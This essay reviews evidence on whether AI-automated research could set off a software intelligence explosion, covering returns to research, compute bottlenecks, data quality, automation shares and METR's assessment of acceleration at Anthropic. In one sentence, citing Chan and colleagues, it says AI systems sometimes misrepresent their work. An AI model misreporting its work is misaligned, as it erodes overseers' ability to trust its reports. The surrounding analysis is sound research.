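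Using Ho and Whitfill's cut in Forethought's calculation lowers the final r from 1.2 to about 0.5. Forethought's own simulation gives labour half the weight in research effort. If compute and labour had grown at the same rate in the past, those weights would imply halving r, instead of cutting it by a quarter as Forethought does, and the final figure would be 0.8. Forethought has a reason for the smaller cut, but its conclusion that progress will probably accelerate depends heavily on that reason being right.

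**Hardware of a fixed size.** Each new generation of chips has let researchers look for algorithms at untried scales, where improvements may be easy to find. Forethought corrects for this by replacing the nine-month doubling time with OpenAI's 16-month figure for a fixed level of performance. The correction could be too small, because Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find.

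Returns to software research may fall over time because some of the best ideas can be used only once. Tadepalli cites removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Forethought assumes that r falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement in software, and that three such improvements will happen by 2030. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, there would be about five such improvements by then, and r would fall from 1.7 to about 0.9. But tenfold growth would also imply a higher starting r, so it is unclear whether faster progress today makes later acceleration more or less likely.

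Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, while Forethought expects it to last for several. They disagree less about how long progress would keep accelerating. With Forethought's middle values, progress starts to slow after slightly less than two orders of magnitude, but it is so fast by then that software could still improve enormously.

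Ho and Whitfill raise a more basic objection, which adjusting r cannot resolve. Economists developed the standard equation for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. After full automation, research effort might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, so a constant fitted to slow growth could be much too high or much too low.

### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

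Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing the compute that older and newer models need to reach the same performance. The newer models also learn from better data, so the comparison counts gains from better data as gains from better algorithms. Some sceptics think better data explains most of the improvement.

If better data drives much of the growth in efficiency, adding many more AI researchers might not speed up progress much. A company can have millions of them looking for better algorithms and still lack new examples of expert work to train on. Suppose efficiency and research effort both triple each year, and better data accounts for half of the efficiency growth on a log scale. Better algorithms alone then raise efficiency about 1.7-fold a year, so r for algorithms is 0.5 instead of 1.

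The usual measures of research effort make the problem worse because they leave out spending on data. If that spending has grown faster than spending on staff and compute, total effort has grown faster than the estimates assume, and the estimated r is too high even for the past.

Ho and Whitfill say they might consider a software intelligence explosion less likely if they learned that most progress comes from data. They also give the main reply, that AI can improve data too, by filtering text, checking answers, writing more varied problems and helping to build the simulated environments used to train models. This reply is strongest for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result. It is weaker for choosing a research direction, since it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

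Cunningham and colleagues cite another reply, from a 2024 study of language models. In it, Anson Ho and others argue that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning that better algorithms get more out of the same data and so partly make up for a shortage of it. Data quality could also have improved a great deal, so their argument doesn't settle how much algorithms and data quality each contributed.

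Existing studies can't show how much progress came from algorithms and how much from data, because they analyse published models whose algorithms and data changed together. An experiment could separate the two by training an old and a new algorithm on both old and new data. If the old algorithm did nearly as well as the new one when trained on the new data, data would explain most of the progress. If the new algorithm did well only with the new data, the progress couldn't be cleanly divided between them, and an estimate of r (the returns to software research) for algorithms alone would mean little.

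### Data that would narrow the range

Knowing the training compute of recent models would improve estimates of the average rate of efficiency gains, but estimating r well requires regular efficiency measurements, say every month. Each measurement would record the compute needed to reach a fixed score, separately for training a model and for running it. To make the figures for running models comparable, companies would also have to report how much extra training compute they used to reduce the compute each model needs to run.

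Research effort must be measured over the same period as efficiency, with data on staff, experiment compute and spending on data. The equation has three unknowns (λ, β and the constant δ), so fitting it to noisy data takes at least four measurements of efficiency, and in practice many more. Even many measurements may not be enough to estimate λ and β separately. In the US data, research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 66 years of observations were worth only about three for this purpose. Periods when a company's hiring or compute growth suddenly sped up or slowed down would therefore be especially informative.

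A breakdown of research spending would improve estimates of r's future value more than estimates of its historical value. Ho and Whitfill think compute accounts for between 59% and 75% of OpenAI's research spending. As that share rises from 59% to 75%, the historical r in their second estimate falls only from 0.99 to 0.93. With compute fixed, r falls from 0.40 to 0.23, because a larger share for compute leaves less for AI researchers to contribute.

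Even complete records wouldn't prove that effort caused the progress, since companies may put more people and chips into areas that already look promising. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this even in chess, where they had the best data. Randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams, as in the test of how well labour replaces compute, would also remove this problem.

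## Measuring whether compute limits research

With a fixed stock of chips, all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r fall below 1, while Forethought's final estimate is 1.2. They differ largely over how much research depends on compute. People who call compute a bottleneck can mean that researchers need chips to run experiments, so millions of extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for a turn. They can also mean that better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, so discoveries would be less useful if training runs stopped growing. Either claim could be true without the other, and testing them requires different evidence.

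### What ten times the labour would achieve

Whitfill and Wu combine labour and compute with a formula that economists use for many pairs of inputs:

R = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here R is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. The formula assumes that σ is constant, whatever the amounts of K and L. If σ is 1, the formula becomes R = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

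The table shows how many times larger research effort becomes if labour grows and compute doesn't, starting from equal amounts and equal weights.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 250,000 | None |

When σ is near 0, a tenfold increase in labour has almost no effect. The rows for σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 differ by a factor of only 2.4 after a tenfold increase, but by a factor of more than 100,000 after a millionfold increase.

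Whitfill and Wu work out what each case would mean after full automation. If σ is above 1, more labour can eventually substitute for more compute, and progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1, as in the standard equation. If σ is exactly 1, the threshold for r rises to 1/(1−γ), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, compute caps research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find this way, a fixed staff of people could have set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

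These conditions describe the long run. With σ at 0.83, research effort could still grow 32-fold before reaching the cap. A σ just below 1 therefore rules out a singularity but not a period in which years of progress take months.

### One data set, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data run from 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assume that a company picks the cheapest mix of researchers and chips for the research it wants to do, which implies that

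ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the company uses σ% more compute per researcher. If the price of compute halves relative to wages and σ is 0.5, the company buys 1.4 times as much compute per researcher, and compute takes up a smaller share of its budget. If σ is 2, it buys four times as much, and compute takes up a larger share. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

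Whitfill and Wu then tried another version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. They replaced research compute with the number of such experiments the company could run, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

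The same behaviour can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company's largest training run becomes 100 times as large, and the company buys 40 times as much research compute per researcher. If we measure the input in raw compute, the company bought far more of it as its price fell, and σ is 1.6. If we measure it in near-frontier experiments, each experiment uses 100 times as much compute, so its price relative to wages has risen tenfold. The company runs 60% fewer of them per researcher, which is a small cut for such a large price rise, so σ is 0.4.

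Whitfill and Wu point out that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate, but it changed it substantially. The near-frontier version has worse data, though. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, although it is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure. The near-frontier estimate then depends only on whether headcount moved with relative prices once training compute is held constant, and it hardly moved.

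The assumed ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments the other 90%. That would make research compute nine times training compute rather than the assumed third, though the two sources may define research and training compute differently. An error that stayed the same every year would cancel out, but one that changed over the decade would bias both estimates, and the near-frontier one badly.

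The other data are patchy too. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used in which year. When they calculate compute prices differently, the raw-compute estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. They call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, but this estimate is below 1, which implies a ceiling on research effort. The ceiling is high, at more than 300 times the starting level with equal weights. The near-frontier estimate stays close to 0 in most of the checks.

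Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive, which seems right. The findings are still useful because they show that the disagreement about σ is largely about whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs.

### Ways round a shortage of experiments

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI companies, researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate from US manufacturing, where σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. They argued that a value that low would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson's reply, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calls compute the best objection to such an explosion but argues that the objection is weaker than it looks.

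Davidson translates each σ into a maximum speed, which is how much faster software would improve today with unlimited AI researchers and no extra chips. Estimates of σ from other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the maximum between 2 and 100 times today's speed. After asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited help, Davidson finds a maximum below 10 times today's speed implausible and concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. This won't persuade someone who thinks the maximum speed is low, because the conclusion about σ follows directly from the judgement about speed. Davidson concedes that a sceptic could make this objection.

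The case for a high maximum speed starts with smaller experiments. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and also twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. (It would also mean that compute became cheaper over the years than its rental price suggests, so the raw-compute estimate of 2.58 would be too high, though the true value would still be above 1.)

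This works only if experiments at a fixed level of capability are good enough. If experiments have to keep up with the largest training runs, better algorithms don't help, because they improve the training run and the experiment by the same factor. Some evidence suggests that size matters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

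Davidson answers that, by this argument, progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet progress hasn't slowed. But the number of these experiments that each company can run may not have fallen. A commenter pointed out that a company whose spending per model rises from $1 million to $100 million can still devote half of its training compute to 500 experiments at a thousandth of full size. Davidson had the impression, but wasn't confident, that companies' largest runs had grown faster than their total compute. The companies have the records that would settle this.

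Researchers could also choose their experiments better and stop the unpromising ones early. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much compute this saves. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them on a single chip, with 40 hours of chip time per task. The baseline for each of the eight tasks was the best attempt from a pool of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much out of its chip time as the best human attempts did (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

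Four doublings a year would be equivalent to a 16-fold annual increase in compute for experiments, whereas the supply of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Applying that result to AI companies would be rash, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. The models' final scores, regardless of compute used, have doubled only every 14.6 months and show no acceleration. So there is good evidence that newer models reach an expert's result with less compute, but much weaker evidence that their lead over that result is growing as quickly.

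Davidson also argues that AI can improve by several routes, and that only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. For instance, companies might build better tools around existing models or use those models to produce better training data. Some of these routes may also need scale. Epoch AI's article suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason or to follow human preferences would probably have been a waste of time.

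Another commenter on Davidson's essay used the same formula to argue against the sceptics. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by three or four. If σ were low, labour would have become the bottleneck long ago and extra chips would now add almost nothing to research, yet companies keep buying them. Davidson accepts this as an argument against a low σ for raw compute. The argument is weaker if the input that matters is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed much less.

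The difference between a σ of 0.83 and a σ of 1 could matter earlier in an explosion than Davidson expects. He expects compute to slow an explosion only in its later stages, because the two values give similar results at first. But with a thousand times the labour, research effort is 32 times as large if σ is 1 and only about 10 times as large if σ is 0.83. If automation supplied the equivalent of 20 million researchers at once, as Chan and colleagues estimate, the gap would be even wider on the first day.

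The two sides' forecasts differ less than their arguments do. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software improves by five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware. Epoch AI's article, which leans towards the view that compute is a strong bottleneck, gives about 15% for nearly the same outcome.

### Algorithms that need large training runs

An earlier study estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements had reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements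 and the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, brought the total to less than 100.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. It needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to the training runs of 2023, which used about 10^22 operations, gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. On a log scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

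Efficiency can therefore appear to rise when nobody has invented anything. Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that kept using the same modern Transformer design would have seen its advantage over the LSTM grow by 63% a year, only because its training runs got larger. Measured against a plainer Transformer, the same design has a constant twofold advantage, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

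Estimates of r, the returns to software research, are calculated as if researchers produced all of this growth. If part of it came from larger training runs, the estimates are too high for a future in which training runs stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and colleagues estimated progress at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Dividing the logarithm of each figure by the logarithm of a threefold yearly growth in research effort gives an r of about 0.4 at small scale and 0.8 at the frontier.

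If the stock of chips were fixed, the gains from old discoveries would stop growing each year, but new discoveries would still bring gains. A company that already has enough compute for enormous training runs would get the full benefit of a new discovery like the Transformer at once. It is unclear how often such discoveries happen, since Gundlach and colleagues found only two changes of this kind in a decade. They also warn that these changes may look unimpressive in small tests, which would make them hard to spot without a lot of compute.

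Josephson makes a similar claim, but a reply to that article points out that researchers found the Transformer and two other major advances in runs that would take about an hour on one modern chip. Those runs used roughly seven orders of magnitude less compute than today's largest training runs. The gap was smaller at the time, so this doesn't show that researchers could have made the discoveries with experiments far below the frontier of their own day. But the reply is right that an improvement doesn't have to be large in a small run, as long as researchers can use a series of small runs to predict how it will do in a large one.

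Companies planning larger training runs also had little reason to look for algorithms that help at a fixed size. Epoch AI's article suggests that such algorithms are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already, but perhaps people weren't looking. The record doesn't show which explanation is right, because no leading company in this period had to manage without more chips.

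One small piece of evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that METR (2026) used to compare people with AI agents. Contestants can't win by making the model bigger, but they still find improvements at a fixed small scale. However, a toy model may have more room for improvement than a frontier one.

The evidence that progress depends on scale itself relies on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM experiments all used fewer than 10^17 operations, and they extrapolated the results to training runs five orders of magnitude larger. Their main result holds if the difference in slope between the two designs is 25% larger or smaller than they measured. But hardly anybody has studied how to train LSTMs at scale, so better settings could narrow the gap. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out the later stages of training. Epoch AI observed in its 2026 article that capabilities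 had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data probably explains that improvement more easily than scale does.

### Experiments on labour and compute

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover, similar to the randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues suggest. The cheaper survey of research managers needs its question about doubling both researchers and compute because duplicated work lowers the benefit of any expansion. Without that question, it would be unclear whether a manager who expected little from extra researchers was thinking of duplicated work or a shortage of chips.

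How much such a study could reveal depends on how much it changes the ratio of labour to compute. With equal weights and no duplication, the formula predicts the following changes in research effort.

| σ | Labour doubles | Compute falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +8% | −89% |
| 0.5 | +33% | −82% |
| 0.83 | +40% | −72% |
| 1 | +41% | −68% |
| 2 | +46% | −57% |

A survey about doubling could show whether σ is near 0, as in Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version. It couldn't distinguish a σ of 0.83 from a σ of 1, because no manager can tell a 40% improvement from a 41% one. Cutting compute to a tenth separates the values a little better and needs no extra staff, but values within the range Davidson considers most likely would still be hard to tell apart. Distinguishing them would take labour-to-compute ratios a thousand times the usual one, which only AI labour makes affordable. Teams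 would also need time to adapt. Davidson notes that economists usually find higher values of σ over longer periods, because firms reorganise around whichever input is plentiful.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the randomised trial as something companies could do, and Whitfill and Wu have said they plan their own trials. Meanwhile, researchers have run smaller experiments on AI agents. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents repeated eight research tasks on much faster chips. The automated review score of their papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concludes that the agents' experiment design, not compute, was the limit.

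That conclusion is fair for these agents, but it doesn't show that compute will be unimportant once AI researchers are good and plentiful. If compute could easily replace skill, the extra compute should have made up for some of the poor design. It didn't help, as one would expect if compute and skill are poor substitutes and skill is currently the scarce input.

*ComputeWise* (2026) measured how much chip time agents waste. Of the 24 runs that kept their chips at least 90% busy, 16 reached the study's threshold for waste, a score of 1.25. Better planning could recover that time without new hardware. But the study used simulated chips and kept only tasks on which agents persistently wasted time, so it can't show how much of its compute a company wastes.

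METR's work on the speedrun comes closer to comparing inputs, because it counts the cost of human labour, AI labour and experiment compute together. METR looks for the budget at which people become better value than AI agents, which was $3,000 or less in preliminary runs. *RSIGym* (2026) offers a way to run many such tests. It gives an agent a fixed budget for producing data, training models and evaluating them, and researchers can change the budget while keeping everything else the same. To estimate σ, they would also have to limit the agent's thinking separately from its experiments.

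Small experiments like these can't show whether their results hold in the largest training runs. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this by taking algorithms that work in small runs and trying them in larger and larger ones. The final step needs as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a handful of organisations could do it.

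## How much AI research can be automated

Unlimited chips would not help much if research still had to wait for people. Debates about automating research often confuse how much of the research AI can do, which limits how fast software can improve, with how efficient software can become, which limits how long the improvement can last. Someone might expect AI to do all the research and still forecast only a brief burst of progress because software will soon reach its efficiency limit, while someone who expects people to keep a tenth of the work might forecast many years of fast progress if they think software has much further to improve.

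### What the remaining human work does to the total

Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks in unlimited quantity. If all the human researchers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − α) times as much labour as before. If no task can substitute for another, research as a whole can speed up by at most this factor, which gives the tenfold limit at 90% automation.

If tasks can partly replace one another, abundant AI work makes up for some of the shortage of human work. For example, thousands of cheap trial runs might partly replace an expert's judgement about which run to do. Tadepalli combines the tasks using a constant elasticity of substitution between them, σ. When σ is below 1, the automated tasks drop out of the formula as their output grows without limit, which leaves

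[(1 − α) × (L/(1 − α))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is what the same people would achieve without AI, so if σ is below 1, AI can speed up research by a factor of at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)). There is no such limit if σ is 1 or more.

| Share automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 59 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 | 760,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 | 600 billion |

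Two forecasters who agree on 90% can therefore differ 37-fold about the most automation could achieve, if one thinks σ is 0 and the other 0.61. The evidence doesn't settle who is right. Tadepalli notes that models of AI-driven growth usually use a σ between 0.5 and 0.67, but those values come from substitution between capital and labour in the whole economy.

The forecasts would differ by much less than 37-fold. If AI supplies 100 times as much labour as people do, instead of an unlimited amount, Tadepalli's formula gives a 68-fold speed-up when σ is 0.61 and still gives a tenfold speed-up when σ is 0. Software progress also speeds up less than research labour does, because Forethought's middle assumption is that doubling research labour makes software improve only 23% faster. Under that assumption, ten times the labour doubles the pace of software progress, and 68 times the labour makes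 it about 3.5 times as fast.

The formula assumes that people do the remaining tasks no faster than before. If AI makes them twice as fast at those tasks, the limit doubles.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) found indirect evidence that σ between coding and other research work is not close to zero. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding. If σ were zero, code would be useless without a matching amount of other work. Staff could at most double that work by giving it all their time, so they could use only twice as much code. If σ were 0.3, an eightfold increase would require AI to make coding 114 times as fast, and staff would now spend 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

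If the same σ held between all research tasks, the limit at 90% automation would be at least 100. But Kwa assumes staff write code only when it is worth their time, and σ could be lower if they actually write a lot of barely useful code. Coding may also be easier to trade off against other work than tasks such as choosing a research direction are.

### A share of what?

AI writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code but completes only 26% of its research and development work with just high-level supervision. The two figures are compatible because coding is only part of that work. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, writing 80% of the code amounts to about 40% of the original work, and less if people still plan and check the code.

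The 26% is closer to α. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's Favaro and Wright sorted the company's model research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only the totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks remain. If the weights come from current staff time, a task's weight shrinks as AI takes it over, so the total understates how much of the original work AI does.

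This figure measures how much of the work AI does alone, not how much it speeds up research. Automating 26% of tasks could speed up research at most 1.4-fold if σ is 0 and 2.2-fold if σ is 0.61. But *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. If σ is 0.61, the 26% and 12-fold figures can both be right only if AI also makes people more than five times as fast at the other 74% of the work. That is possible, but the staff may be overestimating their productivity gain.

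It is unclear where automation will stop. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how strongly they would hold research back. They mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. Extrapolating from the growing length of tasks that AI can complete, they suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate projects that last months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people and may never do so.

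### Agents that pick only the low apples

A fixed share of automated tasks may be the wrong way to describe what agents do. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but slowly. An agent picks quickly and cheaply, but only up to a certain height. If h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, then

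apples remaining = h × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find those five times as fast per dollar as people do. The table shows the share of all apples that people and agents would each find alone if r_H = 1 per million dollars.

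| Spending | Agent alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 38% | 18% |
| $1 million | 60% | 63% |
| $2 million | 60% | 86% |

The agent starts well ahead and then stalls. The best way to split $1 million is to spend about $360,000 on the agent and the rest on people. That $360,000 is enough for the agent to find half of the apples, and the agent and the people together find 74%.

In the standard equation, better AI researchers permanently raise the pace of progress. In the apple-picking model, a new agent causes a jump, after which people again remove the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as before. The next jump requires an agent that can reach higher. One agent may therefore be worth a week of a person's work without two being worth two weeks, because the first has already picked the low apples. Cunningham and Shetty's loose estimates of what an agent could contribute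 in March 2026 range from a week to a month of professional work.

Their examples fit the pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 worked, and together they brought an 11% improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two changes made with the help of AI gained about 1.2% and 0.9%, while Muon, a training method that people invented, gained 21%. These results are from April 2026 or earlier, and newer models probably do better.

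The model doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. If each doubling of the task length that agents can handle lets them find enough improvements to more than double it again in the next generation, progress sustains itself. Whether this happens depends on how many fairly easy improvements are left. Tadepalli objects that the model treats AI labour as abundant and so ignores efficiency. Cunningham and Shetty also leave out how AI makes people faster, and the possibility that each human discovery puts new improvements within an agent's reach.

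Researchers could test the model by continuing to run the same agent on the same problem to see whether it eventually stops making gains, as happened in METR's speedrun experiment. Data from a whole company are much less informative, because new AI models arrive so often that a series of jumps would look like smooth progress.

### From more code to faster progress

Most evidence on how much AI helps researchers comes from asking them. A survey by METR (2026) asked about both speed (how much less time tasks take) and value (how much more useful work people get done). Speed can exaggerate the benefit because people take on tasks that AI does quickly but they would not otherwise have bothered with. Kwa gives the example of a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. If AI builds it in an hour instead of a week, that is a 40-fold gain in speed, but research may hardly benefit.

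People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa says respondents in a METR survey estimated a roughly twofold gain, but this is also a self-report. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

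Randomised trials have become harder to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers declined to join METR's follow-up trial because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably made AI look less helpful than it was. Developers who ran several agents at once also couldn't reliably say how long each task had taken.

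METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids both problems. Everyone in this pilot used AI, but METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, so nobody could switch to tasks that suited the AI. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in 4.4 hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The trial covers only one engineering task and doesn't measure the speedup over working without AI.

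Even a real gain in researchers' output speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. Kwa's calculation starts from the eightfold increase in code. If coding was half of the job, nothing else got faster and σ is 1, each researcher's output rises by √8, or 2.8-fold. Research also needs compute, so Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the pace of research rises with the 0.55th power of researchers' output. Software is only one source of AI progress, so the last row below assumes that software accounted for half of it and that compute keeps growing as before.

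| Quantity | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code merged per person | 8 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times |
| Pace of software progress | 1.8 times |
| Pace of AI progress overall | 1.4 times |

The starting figure may be too high, because AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In METR's early trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, Kwa's estimate of the gain per researcher falls to about twofold. But AI surely helps with more than code, which would raise the estimate. Kwa's central estimate for the effect of coding agents is about 2.5, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

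### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

TasteVal tests the ability to choose good experiments separately from coding ability. On this test, Claude Opus 5.5 used its chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. So AI already beats experts at choosing experiments when the task has a set goal and quick feedback, although people often expect humans to keep doing this work. Choosing good experiments may still be harder to automate than coding.

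AI has done worse at inventing methods. Cunningham and Shetty cite several benchmarks from 2025 on which agents made code faster but failed to find new algorithms. On another benchmark, AlgoTune, an agent sped up code 142-fold by replacing plain Python with calls to a library of fast routines. Karpathy said the agent's improvements to the small language model were real but not yet ground-breaking research, and found agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

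Chan and colleagues report that in an early test of the whole research process, an automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They add that workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference.

One workshop paper is a small sample, but these results suggest that AI can do most of the work on a well-defined problem and still miss the deeper improvements, as in the apple-picking model. Chan and colleagues also point out that AI systems sometimes misrepresent their work. If people have to check everything that agents report, the checking also limits overall progress.

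These tests also become outdated quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

### Has progress at Anthropic sped up?

The most direct evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

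Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of a 1.9-times speedup, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

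METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra estimates how much AI must increase research labour to double the pace of AI progress. If software and compute each supplied half of past progress, and compute grows as before, software must improve three times as fast. That takes nine times as much labour if labour and experiment compute matter equally to software research. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the initial requirement at four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the requirement might now be about ten times.

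This calculation magnifies any error in METR's estimate. With the half-and-half assumptions and no allowance for ideas getting harder, an overall pace 1.4 times as fast requires about 3 times the labour, and a pace 1.9 times as fast requires about 8 times. The full range of 1.1 to 2.9 for pace becomes 1.4 to 23 for labour. Cotra points out that a tenfold gain is close to the 12-fold gain staff report, but the match is weak support because the range is so wide. Kwa's 2.8 is lower partly because it describes an earlier period and counts only coding.

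If the 1.9 is right and AI labour explains it, software would be improving 2.8 times as fast as before, which is also evidence about compute bottlenecks. With equal weights and a σ between research labour and experiment compute below about 0.6, extra labour alone could not produce that speedup, however much was added. AI would also have to get more out of each experiment, as TasteVal suggests it can.

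Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks the company had already crossed it, though in a securities filing in early November Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past the company's early warning threshold.

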